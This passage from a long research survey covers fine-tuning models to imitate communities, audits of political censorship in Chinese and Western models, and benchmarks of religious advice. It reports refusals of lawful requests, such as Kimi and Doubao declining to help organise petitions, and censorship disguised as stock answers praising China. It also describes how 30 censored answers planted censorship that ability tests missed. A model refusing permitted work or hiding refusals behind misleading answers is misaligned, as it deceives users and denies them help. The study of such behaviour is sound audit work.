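| ModernBERT, a small classifier | 0.74 | not tested |

The small fine-tuned models beat every prompted one, though 0.65 is much closer to chance than to a perfect score. Asking the prompted models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their results. With the simplest prompts, they rejected more than 80% of the comments members valued most. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it marked down short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand. In expert communities, it sometimes approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

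The prompted models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The comments date from 2016 and 2017. A comment's score also depends on how early somebody posted it and where it appeared in the thread, so nobody knows how well someone who understood the community perfectly could do on this task.

Much of what the classifiers learnt wasn't specific to one community. ModernBERT scored 0.74 when trained on each community separately and 0.73 when trained on all 15 together. A simpler statistical model gained more from separate training, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.65 when trained on all the communities together.

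### Why the two results differ

In the experiment with the bloggers, a system prompt nearly matched fine-tuning, whereas in *VASTU* no prompt did, but the tasks were quite different. The blogger model had to write responses that fell into a few broad categories in roughly the right proportions, so it could succeed by reproducing what such bloggers usually say. In *VASTU* the model had to distinguish between individual comments from the same community. Two socialists' comments, for example, may get very different numbers of upvotes even if the two agree completely.

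For a third experiment, reported in *Handle with Care* (2026), Wen, Lim and Ma collected 207 Reddit communities' reactions to news about COVID-19 in 2020, taking up to five of the most upvoted comments under each article. They asked two Gemini models to write a comment on each article, with and without the name of the community. With the name, the models reflected each community's usual attitudes and tones more accurately, but their match to its reactions to particular articles improved much less. On individual articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time without the name and 62% with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 59% to 63%.

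That measure left little room for improvement, because even the community's own top comment scored only 68%. There was more room on another measure, the correlation between a model's ranking of the articles from worst to best received and the community's ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when it was given the name, and the top comments reached 0.57.

The name made the newer model's tone more accurate for 95 communities and less accurate for 75. An average over many groups is therefore a poor guide to how a prompt will affect one congregation. Wen and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so their results can't show whether training would have fixed this.

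### Distinctive or natural

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, worked on a larger scale, with 16 million comments from 112 Reddit communities about city life. They asked what should count as a community. It could be a forum, or subreddit, with its own name and rules, or a group of people who use the same forums, reply to each other or write about similar things. The researchers grouped the users in five ways. For each grouping, they trained a Granite model with 3 billion weights on the ten largest groups, naming the group in the system prompt.

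One measure of success is perplexity, which shows how surprised a model is by real comments it hasn't seen. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has two tokens, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. The model is then as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time.

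Training reduced perplexity by 16% to 34%, depending on the grouping. Some of this reduction had nothing to do with particular communities, because a model trained on all the comments together, without group names, had a perplexity 22% lower than the original model's. It had presumably learnt how people write on Reddit.

To see whether the generated comments differed between groups, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a comment's words which group it was meant to represent. With ten groups, guessing would score 0.10. They also measured how closely each model's comments, taken together, resembled real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

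| How users were grouped | Perplexity | Identifiable | Resembles real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.0 | – | 0.025 |
| By subreddit | 38.3 | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| By forums in common | 40.6 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| By forums and content | 42.6 | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| By replies | 43.5 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| By content | 49.0 | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The best score for identifying a community was 0.26, which is well above chance but means that most comments couldn't be placed correctly. The team didn't run the same test on real comments, so there is no ceiling to compare this score with. Some real comments might be just as hard to place, since many people on a gardening forum, for example, write things that could appear on any forum.

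The more identifiable the comments were, the less they resembled real ones as a whole. Ghaffari and colleagues report this trade-off without explaining it. The model trained by subreddit used the least varied vocabulary of the five, so it may have learnt to rely on a few words typical of each forum. That would make its comments easy to recognise but repetitive, whereas real members don't mention their community's favourite subject in every sentence. A church's model that mentioned grace in every answer would be easy to identify, but members might find it a caricature.

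### Novels by decade

Printed books are edited and, unlike forum posts, carry a date. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, gathered 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and trained separate copies of three models on each decade's books. They then had the models finish sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" and counted the kinds of people who appeared in the completions.

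When Llama 3 was trained on novels of the 1950s, 8% of its answers described a woman and 60% a man. When it was trained on novels of the 2010s, the shares were 22% and 42%. The remaining answers didn't make the gender clear. An increase in women is plausible, but each version gave 50 answers, so the number describing a woman rose from 4 to 11. By the usual formula, the margins of error for the women's shares are about 8 and 11 points. In the versions for the periods in between, the women's share went from 4% to 8% and back to 4%, which may be chance.

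The same caution applies to the explanations. Another sentence was about who had defaced a monument, and the share of answers that named Muslims rose from 26% in the 1990s version to 38% in the 2000s version. Madhusudan and colleagues connect the rise to the attacks of September 2001, but the share had already been 34% in the 1960s version and 36% in the 1980s version.

The novels of the 1950s contain no mention of a CEO that a word-counting method could use. The model still answered, so it must have combined the books' general treatment of men and women with what it had learnt in pretraining. This helps a group that wants its model to apply old texts to new questions, but it makes the answers hard to trace. A historical society that asks such a model what people in 1955 thought of working mothers can't tell how much of the reply comes from the old texts and how much from pretraining.

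After training, the three models agreed on some stereotypes. All of them described a nurse as a woman 69% to 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the result depends more on the books than on the model. But the models still differed considerably on other roles. The top student in a physics class was a woman in 47% of Gemini's answers, 34% of Llama's and 15% of Mixtral's.

Training on old texts can therefore give a model the assumptions of their time, even on subjects the texts don't discuss. A religious order that trains a model on a century of its own writings may want the theology of the 1950s but not that decade's ideas about who runs a company.

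### Whose words fill a corpus

A community's archive isn't a representative sample of its members' views. The novelists in the book study were mostly white, Christian and heterosexual, and mostly men, though less so in recent decades. A bestselling novelist's characters may also hold views the author rejects.

On forums, a few people write most of the text, and next-token training gives each person weight in proportion to how much they wrote. In a group of 100 members where five have written 1,000 posts each and the other 95 have written 10 each, the five account for 5,000 of 5,950 posts, or 84%. If those five are the ones who enjoy arguments, a model trained on the archive will seem to come from a much angrier group than the real one. A group can reduce the problem by limiting how many posts it takes from any one author.

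Researchers often narrow the selection further. Jiang and colleagues counted people as Democrats only if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and as Republicans only if they followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. Ghaffari and colleagues kept only users with at least ten comments in at least two forums, and Chu and colleagues kept the tweets that a language model found most predictable. These choices produce cleaner data and more distinct communities, but they also remove undecided people, people who post little and unusual tweets, which makes it easier for a model to look like "the community".

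Dissenters' views are the hardest to recover. Goyal and colleagues excluded comments that moderators had removed and everything written by banned members, so those members have no influence on what the study treats as the community's values. Upvotes also favour the majority. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that approximating a community's behaviour inherently excludes its minorities.

In an organisation with an official press, the bias may come from who had permission to write. A church's archive may hold forty years of sermons by a dozen ministers but almost nothing by ordinary members or people who left. A model trained on it could accurately reproduce the ministers' position on divorce but reveal little about how members treat a divorced neighbour. Training can then exaggerate the imbalance, since Liu and colleagues found in their survey experiment that models amplify a majority in their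 training examples.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. A group that wants a model of its doctrine should train on the official texts, but it shouldn't present the model's answers as what its members think. It could also store the author and date with every document, so that anyone can check who wrote the texts on a given topic.

### Refusals, truth and advice

Fine-tuning can make a model sound more like a community but less truthful. For *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Brach, Beltoft and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on posts from Moltbook, a site where AI agents write to each other. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 37% to between 19% and 23%. Training the same model on an equal amount of ordinary Reddit text lowered the score to 21%, so the effect doesn't seem specific to the agents' writing. The experiment can't show whether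 false claims in the posts or the training itself caused the decline. A group that tested only whether its model sounded like the community would miss this drop in truthfulness.

A second score, for harmful or hostile attitudes, was too variable to show a clear trend. The original model scored 93 out of 100. After light, medium and heavy training on Reddit posts, the scores were 93, 75 and 87, with a margin of 17 points either way on the 75.

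None of the experiments that compared a trained model with its community also counted refusals, though there is reason to expect that training changed them. Chu and colleagues mixed the tweets with 52,000 examples from Alpaca, the general training set that raised harmful compliance most in some of the models described earlier. If they started from a chat model, the Alpaca examples, rather than the tweets about dieting, may have made it refuse less often. A group might then mistake the model's new frankness for the community's.

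A model that imitates a community well is least likely to be useful when it gives advice. Chu and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen people for eating disorders. The model of a community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape, compared with 13.3 for the model of a community that opposes them. The researchers see this as a way to find communities at risk without questioning vulnerable people. No community members filled in the questionnaire, so nobody knows how closely the models' scores match theirs. The model of the community that promotes eating disorders may well be a faithful imitation, but it would give terrible advice to a fifteen-year-old who asked it about food.

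Most communities are far less dangerous than that, but people do write differently for their friends than for a stranger in trouble. A forum full of jokes about bad landlords doesn't show what its members would tell a tenant facing eviction tomorrow. To test for this, a group could write about thirty new questions, including requests for advice and some questions that members would decline to answer. Several members, including some who often disagree with the majority, would answer each question before seeing the model's reply. Other members could then judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, and say which sounded most like the group and which they would be willing to give to a stranger.

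## Audits of released models: political refusals that travel with the weights

Groups that want a strong open-weight model often choose a Chinese one, and Chinese regulations require AI companies to restrict some political content. These models are therefore a good test of whether a maker's restrictions remain after a model is downloaded. Researchers test this with audits, giving several finished models the same requests and comparing the answers. Audits don't require access to training data or hidden states, so outsiders can test both hosted and open-weight models.

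An audit's result can depend on which questions it uses. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that o3-mini-high, an American model from OpenAI, also refused about 83% of a public collection of 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the questions asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, so the collection tested ordinary safety training more than political censorship.

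### Changing one detail of a request

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided this problem by using only lawful, peaceful requests. In each one, an ordinary citizen wanted help with a political matter such as pension reform or voter identification. The researchers varied the city, which was in China, in a foreign democracy or invented, and whether the citizen supported or opposed the government's policy. They also varied whether the citizen wanted to organise other people, for example in a petition or a strike, or to write something alone, such as an opinion piece.

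The 18 topics gave 18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 requests. The Chinese, foreign and invented versions of a request differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Another 12 requests concerned non-political matters such as a charity book drive.

The team tested four American models, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of political requests in English that each group refused.

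| Models | In China | Abroad | Invented place | Organising others | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Open-weight | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 62 percentage points when a request was set in China instead of a foreign country. Kimi, for instance, gave practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. AI judges labelled the answers, and people who labelled a sample of 480 found a similar gap.

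Earlier research on Chinese social media, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but delete posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern. They refused 41.7% of requests to write something against the government's policy, but 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of it. The highest rate, 65.7%, was for requests to organise people against it. For the non-political events, asking for help organising others raised the refusal rate by only 8 points, though 12 requests are too few for a precise comparison.

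The averages don't show how much the companies differed. Organising raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 points but barely changed DeepSeek's. Doubao also refused 61.1% of the requests set abroad, compared with 11% to 13% for the other three.

The models refused many requests for solitary criticism even though they could tell these apart from requests about organising. When asked only to classify the requests, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled political writing as non-organising 95.2% of the time. Doubao often refused to classify requests about organising people in China.

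The open-weight pair, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, is closer to what a small group would run. Its gap between China and abroad was 14.6 points, much less than 62, but that figure combines an American and a Chinese model. If Llama had no gap, Qwen's would be about 29 points.

The larger figure, 86.1%, can't be applied to downloaded copies. Liu and colleagues reached the four Chinese models through hosted services and counted blocks by the service as refusals, so the figure includes the effect of any filters. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of the serving layer from those of the weights.

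### Refusals that look like answers

The same audit in Chinese produced fewer open refusals. The Chinese models' gap between China and abroad fell from 62 points to 18, while the effect of organising stayed at nearly 30 points. But the models redirected the user or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting these replies as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese to 32 points, so deflection explains only part of the difference between the languages.

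Wrong answers can also conceal refusals. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Some of these errors may come from a lack of knowledge, since the GPT models made them too.

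DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, mostly avoided political questions without openly refusing. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models had not flagged as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer praising China to 97.3% of them and declined only 2.7%. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. A test that looked for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all of this censorship, and would also miss the slant in the altered Qwen3.5 that no longer refuses.

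R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives an auditor something to compare the answer with. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. They scored each reply with

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

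If the reasoning contains four words from the topic's name and the answer contains one, the score is 25. For 72 topics the score was 0, because the reasoning named the topic and the answer didn't mention it. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal, scored 0. But the score only counts words, so an answer that uses synonyms can score 0, and one that names the topic and then recites the government's position can score 100.

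Missing reasoning is another warning sign. R1 skipped its reasoning in all the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, checked 300 replies from a smaller DeepSeek model and found that 96% of its refusals had empty reasoning. But only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The others included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the party's line. Someone running such a model locally can search for replies with empty reasoning and then read them.

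### Filters that stay behind

Some political refusals come from the serving layer, so they aren't included when someone downloads a model's weights. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models through OpenRouter. When asked "Is Taiwan a country?", Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned a server error, which suggests that a filter blocked the request. It did answer other questions, and called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. A filter and the model's own answers can support the same policy. Outsiders can't check how Qwen3 Max would respond without a filter, because Alibaba hasn't released its weights.

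Such filters can also block requests that have nothing to do with politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested models on questions about companies' annual reports, such as how much revenue had grown. The eight Chinese models refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, and the other models never refused. Fifteen of the refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which each rejected the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The service returned the message "Content Exists Risk", which Qiu and colleagues also received for four of their topics.

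The clearest evidence that a filter was responsible comes from Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own service refused 20 of the questions, including six about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. When Spörer sent the same requests through another company's service, the model answered all 20. The model was the same, so the refusals must have depended on the route. (The count of 18 leaves out these 20, because the benchmark kept the answers from the second route.) A downloaded copy of Kimi K2.6's open weights wouldn't include Moonshot's filter. A group that uses a hosted model with retrieval could get the same kind of refusal if a passage from its archive mentions a politician who triggers the host's filter.

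Both of Kimi's routes were hosted, but Naseh and colleagues ran a local copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B on the questions that R1 had censored. It clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The model was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, though the researchers give no count of refusals there. The 13 don't include answers that merely followed the party's line, and other questions might have exposed more of QwQ's own limits. Even so, a group that tried QwQ only on the website would expect far more refusals than a local copy gives.

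R1's censorship, by contrast, persists in the weights that DeepSeek released, so running the model privately doesn't remove it. Two Chinese reasoning models from early 2025 thus gave opposite results, which shows that whether a downloaded model still follows its maker's policy depends on the model.

Censorship also depends on the task. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, they saw no sign of it. A newsroom that used the model only for translation might not discover its political censorship until a reporter asked it a direct question.

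### What other models inherit

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. DeepSeek made six smaller models this way by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions that R1 had censored. The training samples may have included few political answers, but DeepSeek hasn't published its selection.

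A small number of such answers can pass the behaviour on. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, or 95.5%. With ten such answers the rate was 82%, and with ten copies of one fixed refusal it was 98.5%. The censorship also spread to other subjects sensitive in China. Scores on three mathematics and science tests differed by less than 4 points from those of a model trained without the added answers, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change.

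If R1 wrote a thousand training examples for a human rights archive, a few dozen stock answers among them could teach the new model to avoid the archive's main subject. Somebody would have to read the answers on sensitive subjects before training, which is possible with a set that size.

Rager and colleagues used an automated search for topics that a model declines, and found that one of DeepSeek's six models, the version of Llama with 70 billion weights, censored criticism of the Communist Party. Naseh and colleagues had measured only 0.15% censorship in the same model. The two teams used different questions, and their settings or chat templates may also have differed. The low figure therefore shows only that the questions Naseh and colleagues used rarely brought out R1's politics, which the smaller models may still share.

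### Retraining R1's political answers

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried to train the censorship out of R1. It identified about 300 censored topics, put together 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and released the retrained weights as R1 1776. In Perplexity's own tests, the new model reasoned as well as the original and no longer censored its answers.

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no refusals or stock answers. For 600 of the questions, they also had AI judges compare its answers with those of the original R1 for accuracy, after making the original reason before replying. One judge rated the original's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and another 62.5%. One R1 1776 answer described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of the democracy manifesto Charter 08, but a judge marked both claims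 as false.

The judges had to choose one answer from each pair, so the percentages don't show how often either model was wrong. Also, both judges were OpenAI models. But the result suggests that the original R1 already had much of the information it was withholding, and that training a model to answer freely doesn't ensure its answers are true.

The researchers tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's hosted service rather than on a downloaded copy. Rager and colleagues found that a version with 70 billion weights resisted censorship at full precision, but refusals that followed the party's line returned when it was quantised to 8 bits. The retraining may have covered the old behaviour without erasing it, so small rounding errors were enough to bring some of it back.

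In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies of models refused about as often as the originals, but the tests used harmful requests, and a copy can still refuse those while answering political questions differently from the original. A group that downloads R1 1776 because of its published results should test the exact file it plans to use with its own political questions.

### Western models have limits too

American models also treated China differently in the audit by Liu and colleagues, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Almost all of these refusals concerned organising other people. Requests of this kind raised the refusal rate by about 22 percentage points for opponents of the government and 7 for its supporters. The models may have been reacting to the danger that protest poses to people in China, or they may have learned a pattern from their training text. Either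 way, an American model may refuse a Chinese activist help that it would give a Canadian.

The language of a question can change American models' answers as well. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Ko similarly found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed all ten questions on Taiwan in English but only eight in Chinese.

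Among the Western open-weight models in Ko's test, Llama 3.3 passed nine of ten questions in both Chinese and English. The French model Mistral Large 3 passed only four in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed five in Chinese and six in English. These scores partly reflect the standard applied by Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, who passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty. A model could fail a question by describing both sides' claims without endorsing either.

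Ko also cites a study of political slant in 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East. Most leaned left or centre-left, and whether a model's weights were open did little to predict its behaviour. An open-weight model is therefore not guaranteed to be politically neutral, wherever it comes from.

Western developers also train their models to decline many requests that have nothing to do with politics. Tulu 3, a version of Llama whose developers published its safety training data, learnt to decline requests on 36 topics. Some were dangerous, but others involved incomplete requests or questions that treat the model as a person. Because the list is public, Rager and colleagues could test their search method against it, and they found about 30 of the 36 topics. Asking Tulu directly for its forbidden topics revealed almost as many. This didn't work for DeepSeek's political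 topics, so a group can't rely on asking a model what it avoids.

### Why an audit cannot show that a law caused a refusal

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity. Companies must register a service with the internet regulator before its public launch. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services had done so by November 2025. The rules probably explain some of the refusals.

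But Chinese and American models differ in more than the laws that govern them. Their developers have different staff and use different training data and methods, and decades of censorship have shaped much of the Chinese text on the internet. A model could learn from that text to avoid a subject without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

Pan and Xu examined whether Chinese training text or weaker models could explain the refusals. The difference in refusals between Chinese and English was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, whereas the models should refuse far more in Chinese if training text were the whole cause. The difference between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on less sensitive questions about China, where weaker models should still do badly. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules, refused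 least, but that may be because it came from an academic group. Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't establish a causal link between the rules and the refusals.

Comparing countries is also difficult with so few models. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models are especially strict about political requests, or just strict in general, by using harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political ones and 100% of the others, and the American models 64.7% and 94.3%. The difference between the two gaps is

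$$(88.8 - 100) - (64.7 - 94.3) = 18.4 \text{ points}$$

This difference is weak evidence that Chinese models are especially strict about politics, because it could be due to chance. The researchers relabelled the eight models in all 70 possible ways, with four "Chinese" and four "American" each time, and 17 of the labellings (24%) gave a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

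The experiment with changed city names avoids this weakness because it compares each model with itself. It shows that mentioning China caused the extra refusals, but not why. The American models also reacted to the mention of China, although their developers don't train them under Chinese law.

Ko goes further and suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its model to promote the Chinese government's position abroad, because DeepSeek Chat did worse in English than in Chinese. The evidence is four questions that it passed in Chinese and failed in English, with none the other way round. If the language made no difference, each of the four would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all four going the same way is

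$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 12.5\%$$

Ko gives 4.6%, but the approximation behind that figure is unreliable for so few questions. Even a much clearer difference between the languages wouldn't show what the developer intended.

Documents can connect a rule to a company's decisions more directly. According to the Chinese regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, while other companies improved their systems for blocking sensitive content. Changes to training data can affect the weights of later models, but a blocking system may stay on the company's servers. Comparing hosted and downloaded versions of a company's models from before and after such a campaign would provide better evidence of what the rules changed, though other changes to the models could also explain any differences.

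## Case reports: religious groups, language communities, activists and journalists

Religious groups complain more about models' advice than about refusals. A hosted model will usually answer a question about a marriage or a dying parent, but a believer may find that the answer assumes values their religion rejects. Two studies from 2026 tested versions of this complaint. The evidence on how groups have responded is weaker, because most of it comes from the people who built the systems.

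### Advice that goes against a user's faith

In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, including Sunni Islam, Roman Catholicism, Buddhism and, for comparison, secular philosophy. Each dilemma came with guidance on what the tradition's most respected texts require. Two judge models scored every conversation against that guidance, from −1 for advice against the user's own tradition to +1 for advice that a wise companion from the tradition would give.

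In a third of the conversations, the tested model received no information about the user's faith beyond what was in the dilemma. In another third, it also received one line describing the user as, for example, a practising Catholic who wanted to live by their faith. In the rest, it received that line and the tradition's one-page guide to giving advice. The user always pushed back against the first answer, and the table gives the average scores after the model replied to the pushback.

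| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated | With the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

When the models weren't told the user's faith, they averaged +0.45 for Buddhist, Taoist and secular users but −0.03 for Catholics and Sunni Muslims. The added line raised the Catholic and Sunni average to +0.40, and the guide raised it to +0.71. A congregation that runs a model for its own members can state their faith in the system prompt, so it could probably get much of this improvement without training.

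The choice of model matters at least as much. Qwen3-235B, an older open-weight model, did worse with the guide than Claude Sonnet 5 did with no information about the user. In one conversation, a grieving Catholic wanted to pay for weekly sessions with a medium, and Qwen drew up a monthly budget that included them, although the Catechism rejects consulting mediums.

Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found that the models tended to answer like a secular therapist, presenting binding rules as options and treating guilt as something to relieve. When one user's weekly work meeting clashed with Friday prayers, Inkling correctly explained that these prayers are an obligation, but then described missing them as "a strategic choice".

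The pushback exposed another weakness. A Catholic user had to decide by Friday whether to consent to assisted dying for their father, who had cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra first recommended palliative care and a priest, which the judge scored +1. When the user asked it to set the faith aside and name the sensible course, it replied that, in secular ethics, the father's own choice would carry great weight, and the score fell to −1.

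One could object that the model did what an adult had asked and said clearly that its answer was secular. It loses points because the benchmark measures advice against the tradition's texts, regardless of what the user wants. A church might want its own model to follow those texts even when a user asks for a secular answer, but a company with users of many beliefs could hardly make that a general rule.

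Two language models scored the conversations, with no human scorers, and one of the two, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also among the tested models. Both judges had the same one-page guide as the models in the third condition, so those models had seen part of the marking scheme. Reviewers who knew the tradition well checked samples for only three of the eight traditions, and they were members of the project team.

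### Advice about joining and leaving

The other study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models treat conversions between religions evenly. A simulated user wrote that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. Twenty models responded to each of the 182 possible conversions (14 × 13) among 14 religions, counting atheism and agnosticism. GPT 5.4 rated the answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 answers, 88% of its ratings were within one point of the human ones.

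The researchers measured unevenness as

$$\text{asymmetry} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}|J_r - L_r|$$

where *R* is the number of religions, *J<sub>r</sub>* the average rating when the user wants to join religion *r*, and *L<sub>r</sub>* the average when the user wants to leave it. Suppose there are three religions. A model's answers average 5 for joining the first and 3.5 for leaving it, 4 for joining the second and 4.5 for leaving it, and 4 for joining the third and 5 for leaving it. The gaps are 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so the asymmetry is 1.

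All twenty models favoured some beliefs over others, Grok 4.20 most of all. On average, they encouraged people to become Catholic, Bahá'í or Sikh and discouraged them from leaving those religions, and were least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses. None openly urged anyone to convert. The models included open-weight ones such as Llama 4, so downloading a model doesn't avoid the problem.

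Israelsen and colleagues, most of whom work at a Latter-day Saint university, decline to call this bias. Some religions don't seek converts, and some ask far more of their members than others, so a thoughtful friend's advice might also vary by religion.

Together, the two studies make it hard to say that models are simply for or against a religion. The same kinds of model that gave warm responses about becoming Catholic often gave Catholics advice that went against their obligations. The pattern was reversed for atheism, where responses discouraged people from becoming atheists but the advice to secular users suited them.

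### Training the advice into the weights

Kadous and colleagues also report a companion experiment, FaithfulWeights, on a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights. They first used context distillation, training the model to give the answers it would give with the faith guidance in its prompt, but without that guidance. A judge filtered the answers before this stage, and preference training followed it. On dilemmas the model hadn't trained on, its score without any guide rose by 0.78 after the first stage and by 0.90 after both, with gains in every tradition.

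A guide in the prompt also lost its effect as more text came between it and the dilemma. The trained model scored higher than the prompted one at every distance tested, up to 12,000 tokens, and its score fell about half as fast. This is a reason to prefer training for long conversations. However, a judge had selected the training answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to give answers that such judges rate highly. The trained model also brought up religion when nobody had mentioned a faith, in 30% of the items on another test compared with 1% before training. An atheist using the model might not welcome this, though a congregation might.

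### BibleAI

Rhema's *Meet BibleAI* describes a smaller project by a company that sells a Bible study app. The company started with Gemma 4 E4B, a model with about 8 billion weights. It continued the model's pretraining on Christian texts, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, and finally used preference training on answers that people had ranked. The weights are free to download, and the smaller of the two versions is 8 GB.

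According to Avertry's model card, *BibleAI*, the second stage used 15,289 examples and the third, the preference stage, used 967 pairs. The trainers went through the examples three times in batches of 16, for about 2,870 weight updates, and through the pairs twice in batches of 8, for about 240. Even so, Rhema says that the preference stage shaped the model's behavior in conversation more than either of the other stages.

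That is plausible, because the team aimed the pairs at particular faults. But it is their own impression, and they give no test scores from before and after the stage. The card lists separate LoRA files for the second and third stages, so an outsider should be able to make the comparison.

Rhema admits that the model leans towards Reformed readings, those of the Protestant tradition that goes back to John Calvin, where it should present several. It doesn't say whether the lean came from the Christian texts, the examples, the preference pairs or Gemma itself. Rhema released the weights before the recipe for its data, so outsiders couldn't trace the cause at the time.

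Any Protestant model has a version of this problem. Kadous and colleagues first tested advice to Protestants with one guide for six families of churches. The models averaged +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas and +0.32 on Methodist ones, mostly because the guide resembled some churches more than others. The team then used the texts of seven Protestant traditions to work out how each would answer 50 pastoral questions. The practical advice was the same for 78% of the questions and differed in substance for 16%, on matters such as oaths, money and the use of force. On about one question in six, a model of "the Bible" therefore has to give one tradition's answer, list the positions or send users to their own church.

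Rhema's app still runs on closed hosted models, and the company expects to keep using them for the foreseeable future because they give users a better experience. Rhema has an incentive to promote its own model, so this admission is more convincing than its praise for BibleAI. It is also consistent with the measured gap between small open-weight models and the best hosted ones.

Someone who downloads BibleAI should check where the file comes from. One model card appears under Avertry's name but lists the repository as rhemabible/BibleAI. The card also lists file hashes, which a group can compare with those in Rhema's own repository.

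### Refusals that communities write themselves

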